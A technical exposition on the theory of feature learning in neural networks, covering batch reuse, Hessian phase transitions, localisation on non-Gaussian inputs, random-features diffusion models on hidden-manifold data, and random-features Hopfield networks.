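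### Reusing samples

A single step with $P$ proportional to $D$ can learn only one direction, even if the teacher depends on several. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a second step. With step sizes $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, both exponents below ½, the second step produces

$$\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{1/2-\alpha_1}\right\rfloor$$

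isolated directions in the weight matrix. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.3 give one direction, and exponents of 0.4 and 0.45 give four.

The samples used in the second step determine which of these directions carry information about the teacher. With new samples, the network can learn only directions in which the teacher has a linear part (an information exponent of one). If the second step reuses the samples of the first, the network can also learn some directions in which the teacher has no linear part.

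The reason is that the first step changes the network's response to its own training samples. In the first step, a unit weights the input $c_\mu$ by roughly $y_\mu f'(u_\mu)$. This moves the unit's preactivation on that same sample by an amount proportional to $y_\mu f'(u_\mu)$. When the sample returns, the weight is

$$y_\mu f'\big(u_\mu+\varepsilon\,y_\mu f'(u_\mu)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ depends on the step size. This expression contains higher powers of the label. Consider the teacher $y=\nu^3-3\nu$, which has information exponent three. The average of $y\nu$ is zero, so the labels themselves have no linear correlation with the teacher's direction, but the average of $y^3\nu$ is 324. A fresh sample lacks the shift, so its label enters the gradient only once.

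Reusing batches can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. A single gradient step needs on the order of $D^3$ samples to learn a direction with information exponent three, which is a billion at $D=1{,}000$. For networks with few hidden units, earlier work showed that variants of gradient descent that reuse batches can learn some targets without a linear part from a number of samples proportional to the dimension, up to logarithmic factors. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) showed that using each batch twice is enough to overcome the limits of one-pass training for a broad class of targets.

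### A threshold for feature learning under full-batch training

Transforming the label does not help if the label is $\nu^2$, because no function of $\nu^2$ reveals the sign of $\nu$. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) calls a direction hard if the average projection on it is zero given the label and the projections on the teacher's other directions. If a label depends symmetrically on two projections $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, their sum is generally an easy direction and their difference a hard one.

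The online equations fail when a network with a fixed number of hidden units trains its first layer by gradient descent on the whole data set, even when the inputs are independent Gaussian vectors of length $N$. Preactivations on test samples are then Gaussian, but the preactivation on a training sample is a Gaussian variable plus a sum of that sample's own contributions to all earlier steps. This memory term is proportional to $N/P$, and the current overlaps $Q$ and $R$ do not determine it.

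Montanari and Wang proved that the weights stay asymptotically orthogonal to every hard direction after any fixed number of steps. During this time the network learns the easy directions and approaches a saddle. If $P/N$ exceeds a threshold, but not below it, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss) has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along the hard directions. Moving along this eigenvector lowers the loss. The weights' initial overlap with it is about $1/\sqrt N$ and should grow exponentially, so escaping the saddle takes a number of steps proportional to $\log N$.

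The predicted threshold is $P/N\approx6.0$ for noiseless labels $\nu^2$ and a single hidden unit with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the rectified linear unit. Simulations from random initial weights, with $N$ between 1,000 and 4,000 and 60 trials per setting, agreed well with this prediction. A spectral method, which estimates the direction from the eigenvectors of a suitable matrix, needs $P/N=0.5$. Starting gradient descent from the output of such a method reduced the number of samples it needed by a factor of about five. The threshold depends on the loss, activation function, learning rate and initialisation.

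The same mechanism explains grokking, a delayed improvement on test data. At $N=5{,}000$ and $P/N=17.5$, the training loss first fell while the test loss hardly moved. Later the weights turned towards the teacher and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay grows as $P/N$ approaches the threshold, because the negative eigenvalue moves closer to the rest of the spectrum.

Montanari and Wang proved the change in the Hessian's spectrum for fixed training times. The evidence that gradient descent then follows the negative eigenvector is a heuristic argument and simulations.

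### Weights that localise on non-Gaussian inputs

Training can also seek out non-Gaussian structure in the inputs themselves. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, generated artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. They drew a Gaussian field $z$ with correlations between nearby pixels and set each pixel to

$$x_i=\frac{\mathrm{erf}(g z_i/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)},$$

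where $Z(g)$ scales the variance to 1. A large gain $g$ produces sharp edges, and a small gain leaves the images nearly Gaussian. The two classes differed only in the distance over which pixels were correlated, which was 2.8 pixels in one and 5.6 in the other.

A two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned to separate the classes with over 98% accuracy in online training. About half of its units developed localised weights, which were large in one small patch of the image and close to zero elsewhere. The patches of different units tiled the image, like the shifted copies of a filter in a convolutional network. The other units learned oscillating patterns. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance as the original images in each class, its accuracy was slightly lower and no unit developed localised weights.

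They measured localisation by the inverse participation ratio,

$$\frac{\sum_iw_i^4}{\big(\sum_iw_i^2\big)^2},$$

which is 1 for a unit that uses a single pixel and 1/784 for a unit that weights all pixels equally. On the Gaussian images it stayed near zero throughout training.

A smaller experiment tested Gaussian equivalence directly, with 8 hidden units, one-dimensional inputs of length 400 and correlation lengths of 8 and 16. The Gaussian prediction for the test error was accurate until about 40,000 samples and then failed. At the same time the weights started to localise, and the kurtosis of the preactivations fell below the Gaussian value of 3.

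These inputs have the form $x=f(u)$, as in the hidden manifold model, but neighbouring coordinates of $u$ have correlations of about 0.98 or higher instead of $1/\sqrt D$. For the class with correlation length 16, the correlation term in the bound of the Gaussian equivalence theorem is about 260, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The theory works early in training because random weights sum over many nearly independent stretches of the input. A localised unit receives only one stretch, where all inputs have similar, often saturated values.

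To find the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt simplified the problem to one unit with a cubic activation function. Its weight update contains a term from the covariances and another from the fourth-order cumulant $\Delta$, which is the part of the fourth moments that a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance lacks:

$$\sum_{j,k,l}\Delta_{ijkl}\,w_jw_kw_l .$$

Up to a factor, the cumulant term is the gradient of the non-Gaussian part of $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^4]$. The weights localised only when this term was included, and they localised more strongly at higher gain. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives effective equations for a single nonlinear neuron on image-like data and finds that their predictions extend to networks with many neurons.

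### Means and covariances come first

The Gaussian theory was accurate at the start of training in the localisation experiment. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjectured that this is general, at least for classification, and that networks first use low-order statistics of the inputs, such as means and covariances, and only later use higher-order ones.

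They analysed a single unit with a sigmoid activation. Two of its inputs came from one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and the others were Gaussian noise. When the gradient is expanded in powers of the preactivation $\lambda$, the term of order $k$ contains averages of $\lambda^kx$, which depend on input moments of order $k+1$. At lowest order the weights point along the difference between the class means. At the next order they become Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects this difference for the covariance within each class. The first non-Gaussian correction comes from the fourth-order cumulant and turns the weights so that the decision boundary moves towards the one that separates the rectangles perfectly. During training, the unit passed through these stages in order.

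Refinetti and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR10 and on three imitations of it. They always measured accuracy on real CIFAR10 test images.

| Training images | What they reproduce | Steps with the same test accuracy as training on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | mean and covariance of each class | about 50 |
| One generative adversarial network per class | also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
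| Images from a diffusion model | higher-order statistics more accurately | about 2,000 |

With batches of 128 images, 50 steps use 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set, so the surrogate with one Gaussian per class is accurate for only a small part of training. The same order appeared in a vision transformer and in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it does not depend on small random initial weights.

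Training on data with precise covariances sometimes works better than training on realistic images. A fully connected two-layer network eventually did better on CIFAR10 when trained on the Gaussian imitation than when trained on the images from the adversarial networks. LeNet, a small convolutional network, did better when trained on the adversarial networks' images.

Sample size has a similar effect to training time. With few samples, the single unit reached the same test error whether it trained on the rectangles or on Gaussian imitations. Training on the rectangles gave a lower test error only with larger training sets.

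Newer data models control the higher-order statistics directly. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (Üre, Demir and Doğan, 2026) uses a two-layer generator whose Hermite coefficients set the skewness and kurtosis of the inputs. In online learning, a two-layer network again learned means and covariances before higher cumulants. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) introduces inputs whose third-order cumulants vanish and whose non-Gaussian signal is in the phase of one Fourier mode. The signal can be placed in the fourth-order cumulants, and a surrogate that matches only means and covariances would lose it.

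### Why the online equations still describe feature learning

The hidden manifold model's equations for online learning seem to contradict these failures. They rely on Gaussian equivalence, but they still describe specialisation, in which student units align strongly with teacher units, and they match simulations.

The alignment in that model is harmless because it is spread over all the inputs. A specialised unit has weights close to $\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_rF_{ir}\tilde w_r$, up to scale. Its overlap $R$ with the teacher and its projection $S_r$ on each latent coordinate are both of order one, the latter as the balance condition requires. Every weight is also of order one, so the preactivation remains a sum of many small terms. The preactivation aligns with $\tilde w\cdot c$, which is Gaussian.

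Whether learned features break Gaussian equivalence also depends on the number of hidden units. In the analysis of one large gradient step, the raw input is Gaussian, so the preactivations of the hidden units on new samples are still Gaussian after the step. The weighted sum that the output unit computes from $N$ hidden units is not Gaussian. The online theory integrates over the preactivations of a fixed number $K$ of hidden units and never treats the sum of their outputs as Gaussian. The conjecture of Goldt and colleagues about trained weights also keeps $K$ fixed. If $K$ grows with $N$, the number of overlaps grows like $K^2$, and small errors in many preactivations can add up in the output.

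A small number of units does not guarantee Gaussian equivalence. The network with 8 units that learned localised weights also trained on fresh samples, but equivalence failed because its weights concentrated on a few inputs. In the hidden manifold model with a random feature matrix, information about each latent coordinate is spread over all $N$ inputs, so a student would lose accuracy by concentrating its weights on a few of them.

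## Generative models trained on hidden-manifold data

In the tasks so far, a student learned to predict a label. A generative model receives only the inputs $x$ and has to produce new ones from the same distribution. Gaussian equivalence also helps to solve this problem if the first layer of the network keeps its random weights.

### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model adds noise to its training data and learns to reverse the process. At noise level $t$, the input $x$ becomes

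$$y=e^{-t}x+\sqrt{\Delta_t}\,z,\qquad \Delta_t=1-e^{-2t},$$

where $z$ has $N$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The noise has variance 0.002 at $t=0.001$ and 0.18 at $t=0.1$, and at $t=5$ almost nothing of $x$ remains. To generate a new sample, the model starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards in small steps. Each step uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of $y$ and points towards regions where noisy data are more common. If $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector, then so is $y$, and the score is $-y$.

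The density of real data is unknown, but a network can learn the score by regression, because the score equals $-\mathbb{E}[z\mid y]/\sqrt{\Delta_t}$. The network $s$ therefore learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\big|\sqrt{\Delta_t}\,s(y)+z\big|^2$$

over the training samples and many draws of $z$. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. As Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, explain, the network never observes the score, only a random target whose conditional average is the score.

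With a finite training set, the minimiser of this objective among all possible functions is the score of the training samples blurred by noise. The backward process then ends at one of those samples, so the model has memorised its data. Earlier analyses of this unrestricted minimiser, which George and Macris cite, found that avoiding memorisation takes a number of samples exponential in $N$, or in $D$ if the data lie on a $D$-dimensional manifold. A network of limited capacity needs far fewer samples.

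### A random-features network for the score

George and Macris solved a case with simple data and a simple network. The inputs come from the hidden manifold model with a Gaussian feature matrix $F$ and a folding function with $a=0$ and $h=1$. The score network is a random features model with $K$ hidden units and weight vectors $w^k$, and training penalises large output weights. The number of units $K$ now grows in proportion to $N$, $D$ and $P$. Each noise level has its own network, whereas practical models share one network across all levels.

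Fitting the output weights is a ridge regression with $N$ outputs, so the minimiser has a closed form. Its test error involves the $K\times K$ matrix of averages $\mathbb{E}[g(\lambda^k)g(\lambda^\ell)]$, where $\lambda^k=w^k\!\cdot y/\sqrt N$. Gaussian equivalence enters here. The noise contributes an exactly Gaussian term to each $\lambda^k$, but the data contribute a term that is Gaussian only in the limit. Replacing the inputs with the linear-plus-noise surrogate gives them the covariance

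$$C=\frac{b^2}{D}FF^\top+\zeta I,\qquad \zeta=1-b^2 .$$

If the activation function $g$ has mean zero and linear coefficient $b_g$, the average for two different units is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\lambda^k)g(\lambda^\ell)]\approx\frac{b_g^2}{N}\,w^k\!\cdot\big(e^{-2t}C+\Delta_tI\big)w^\ell .$$

### Why the second moments need a sharper estimate

These averages are only of order $1/\sqrt N$, because random weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. The central limit theorems that George and Macris build on have an error of the same order. At $N=10{,}000$, a typical entry of the matrix is about 0.01, and so is the error the theorems allow, up to constants.

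Errors of this size could change the limiting test error. They affect it through terms of the form $\frac1N\mathrm{tr}(EA)$, where $E$ is the matrix of errors and $A$ is a matrix with bounded eigenvalues. Such a term is at most of order $\|E\|_F/\sqrt N$. Since $E$ has about $N^2$ entries of size $1/\sqrt N$, $\|E\|_F$ is of order $\sqrt N$, and the bound does not vanish as $N$ grows.

George and Macris therefore claim that for smooth functions $g$ with mean zero, the error in these averages is at most of order $N^{-1+\varepsilon}$ for any small $\varepsilon>0$, with probability close to 1 over the random weights. The bound on the trace then becomes $N^{\varepsilon-1/2}$, which tends to zero.

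The improvement comes from averaging a product of two functions with mean zero. Suppose the surrogate's variance for $\lambda^1$ is off by $1/\sqrt N$. The average of $g(\lambda^1)g(\lambda^2)$ then changes by this amount times $\frac12\mathbb{E}[g''(\lambda^1)g(\lambda^2)]$. Since $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ are nearly independent and $g(\lambda^2)$ has mean zero, this factor is also of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the change is of order $1/N$. The proof interpolates from the surrogate preactivations to the original ones and shows that the joint cumulants of order three and higher, which are zero for a Gaussian, are typically of order $1/N$ or smaller.

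George and Macris prove the claim only when $g$ is a polynomial and the folding function has finitely many Hermite coefficients, which makes it a polynomial too. Their theorem on the test error assumes instead that both functions have bounded slope. Only polynomials of degree at most one have bounded slope, so the theorem relies on the unproved part of the claim whenever the manifold is curved. For a linear folding function, the original and surrogate preactivations have exactly the same distribution, so the result for linear manifolds does not depend on the claim.

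### Linear manifolds: the samples needed grow with the latent dimension

With $f(u)=u$, the data fill a flat $D$-dimensional subspace. The component of the noisy input perpendicular to this subspace, $y_\perp$, is pure noise, so the perpendicular part of the score is $-y_\perp/\Delta_t$. This part becomes large at low noise, with a magnitude about 500 times that of $y_\perp$ at $t=0.001$. Within the subspace, the score stays of order one, and its form depends on the data distribution.

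Even a network that memorises its training data gets the perpendicular part right, because its output near a training sample $\bar x$ is close to $-(y-e^{-t}\bar x)/\Delta_t$, and $\bar x$ has no perpendicular component. If the data lie on a line in the plane, such a network correctly pulls every point towards the line, and its only error is pulling points along the line towards the nearest training sample. The network therefore needs samples only to learn the correct output along the $D$ directions within the subspace.

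The formulas of George and Macris support this. With $K=1{,}000N$ and rectified linear units, they computed how many samples are needed to bring $\Delta_t^2$ times the mean squared error of the learned score below a threshold such as 0.2. Known guarantees for the quality of generated data depend on this scaled error. The required $P/N$ grew approximately linearly with $D/N$, so the required number of samples grows with the latent dimension.

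The two parts of the score also explain how the error changes with the size of the network. When $K$ is below $P$, the training and test errors agree and the network generalises. Memorisation sets in around $K=P$. Beyond it, the perpendicular part of the score improves while the part within the subspace gets worse. At low noise and small $D/N$, the improvement can outweigh the worsening at first, so the score error falls as the network grows. In much larger networks, the error within the subspace dominates.

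Memorisation can also affect some directions within the subspace before others. In *Losing dimensions* (2024), a deep network learned the score of a 7-dimensional linear manifold in 30 dimensions from about 1,000 samples. The data had variance 1 in two latent directions and 0.3 in the other five. As the noise level fell, the learned score first had the structure of a 7-dimensional manifold, then of one with fewer dimensions.

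### Curved manifolds: the advantage shrinks

George and Macris then made the folding function slightly nonlinear, with $f(u)=0.975u+0.223(u^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where the quadratic part carries only 5% of the variance. This small change greatly reduced the benefit of a low latent dimension. The score error hardly fell further as $K$ increased beyond $P$, and the curves for different latent dimensions moved closer together.

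The surrogate covariance $C$ explains this result. Its term $\zeta I$ adds independent noise of variance $\zeta$ in all $N$ directions. For a linear folding function, $\zeta=0$ and the surrogate lies in the $D$-dimensional subspace. When $b=0$, $\zeta=1$ and the surrogate is an isotropic Gaussian that does not depend on $D$. For intermediate $\zeta$, each training sample has its own displacement perpendicular to the subspace, so a memorising network gets the perpendicular part of the score wrong as well.

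The size of the effect depends on how $\zeta$ compares with the noise variance $\Delta_t$. Since the network's error is the same on the surrogate as on the real inputs, and the best denoiser for Gaussian data is linear, no random-features network can have a loss below

$$1-\frac{\Delta_t}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(e^{-2t}C+\Delta_tI\big)^{-1}.$$

The table evaluates this bound for a random feature matrix.

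| Folding function | $t=0.001$, $\delta=0.1$ | $t=0.001$, $\delta=0.5$ | $t=0.1$, $\delta=0.1$ | $t=0.1$, $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear ($\zeta=0$) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 5% nonlinear ($\zeta=0.05$) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| no linear part ($\zeta=1$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

At $t=0.001$, the nonlinear part of the data has 25 times the variance of the noise. The network cannot separate the two, and its loss is barely lower than that of always outputting zero. At $t=0.1$, the noise is larger than the nonlinear part, and much of the advantage remains.

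This failure is a limitation of the network, since the data still lie on a $D$-dimensional manifold. With the exact score, one could find the nearest point on the curved manifold and compute the noise in the perpendicular directions. At $\delta=0.1$ and very low noise, the exact score's loss would again be about 0.10. In the proportional limit, a network with frozen random features can use only the linear part of its input, so it cannot fit the curved manifold. George and Macris suggest studying fully trained networks, whose features may adapt to the manifold.

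### Gaussian data and the time at which a model memorises

*Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2026) uses the same kind of score network on simpler data. It mainly analyses isotropic Gaussian data, which fill all $N$ dimensions, so the number of samples needed grows with $N$. It also solves the case of data on a $D$-dimensional subspace. The crossover from generalising to memorising lies at $K=P$ here too.

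How strongly the network memorised also depended on the number of noise vectors drawn for each training sample, which in practice grows with every pass through the data. With unlimited draws and more units than samples, the network memorised. With a single draw, the error of the score at low noise was at least 100 times smaller, and it peaked at $K=P$ as in ordinary regression. George and colleagues found the same trend in a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, trained on Fashion-MNIST.

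These results describe networks at the minimum of the loss. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied training before that point. They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on $P$ greyscale photographs of faces, with $P$ from 128 to 32,768. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of images, while memorisation began after about $300P$ steps. The two times coincide at roughly 330 images. With more images the gap between them widens, and stopping training within it gives good, new images. Repetition of the samples does not explain the delay in memorisation, because the delay also appeared when every step used the whole training set.

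Their theory uses isotropic Gaussian data, a random-features network, and Gaussian equivalence to find the eigenvalues of the matrix of feature averages. As for the linear student in online learning, each eigenvector relaxes at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. When $K$ is much larger than $P$, and $P$ much larger than $N$, two groups of eigenvalues matter:

- About $N$ eigenvalues are of order $K/N$ and do not depend on $P$. The network learns the true score along their eigenvectors, in a time that is independent of the number of samples.
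- About $P$ eigenvalues are of order $K/P$. Along their eigenvectors the network learns details of the particular training set, and this takes longer by a factor of order $P/N$.

| Analysis | Data | What it describes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| George and Macris | hidden manifold | minimum of the loss | samples proportional to $D$ if the manifold is linear |
| George and colleagues | isotropic Gaussian, or Gaussian on a subspace | minimum of the loss | memorisation above $K=P$; samples proportional to $N$ for isotropic data |
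| Bonnaire and colleagues, theory | isotropic Gaussian | whole training run | memorisation time proportional to $P$ |
| Bonnaire and colleagues, experiments | photographs of faces | whole training run of a U-Net | same |

Bonnaire and colleagues name hidden-manifold data as a next step for their theory. For a linear manifold, the surrogate suggests that only $D$ latent directions would carry information about the data. The time to memorise might therefore depend on $P/D$ instead of $P/N$, but this is a guess.

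### A Hopfield network that finds the feature matrix

The Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, also behaves differently when its data come from a hidden manifold. It has $N$ units with values 1 and −1, and it stores $P$ examples in the couplings $J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_\mu x_i^\mu x_j^\mu$. Starting from a corrupted example, each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input, and the network recovers the example if $P$ is small enough. For independent random examples the limit is $P\approx0.138N$. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (Negri, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) considers a network that stores the examples $x=\mathrm{sign}(Fc/\sqrt D)$, where the entries of $F$ are 1 or −1. The capacity falls as $D/N$ decreases, because the examples become more correlated. Beyond that capacity, the network at first retrieves nothing useful. If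 $D/N$ is below about 0.138, adding still more examples leads to a second transition, after which the network retrieves the columns of $F$, one for each latent coordinate, although it never stored them. The surrogate covariance explains this second transition. For very large $P$, $J_{ij}$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]\approx\frac{b^2}{D}\sum_rF_{ir}F_{jr}$, which is the coupling of a Hopfield network that has stored the $D$ columns of $F$.

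A state that matches a column of $F$ violates the balance condition, so Negri and colleagues treated the corresponding latent coordinate separately and applied Gaussian equivalence to the others. Their predicted transition agreed well with simulations at $D/N=0.03$. The predicted capacity is approximate because the calculation uses the simplest form of the replica method, which gives a negative entropy for the storage of examples. According to *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024), a network beyond the second transition also retrieves examples it has never stored, as mixtures of the columns it has learned.
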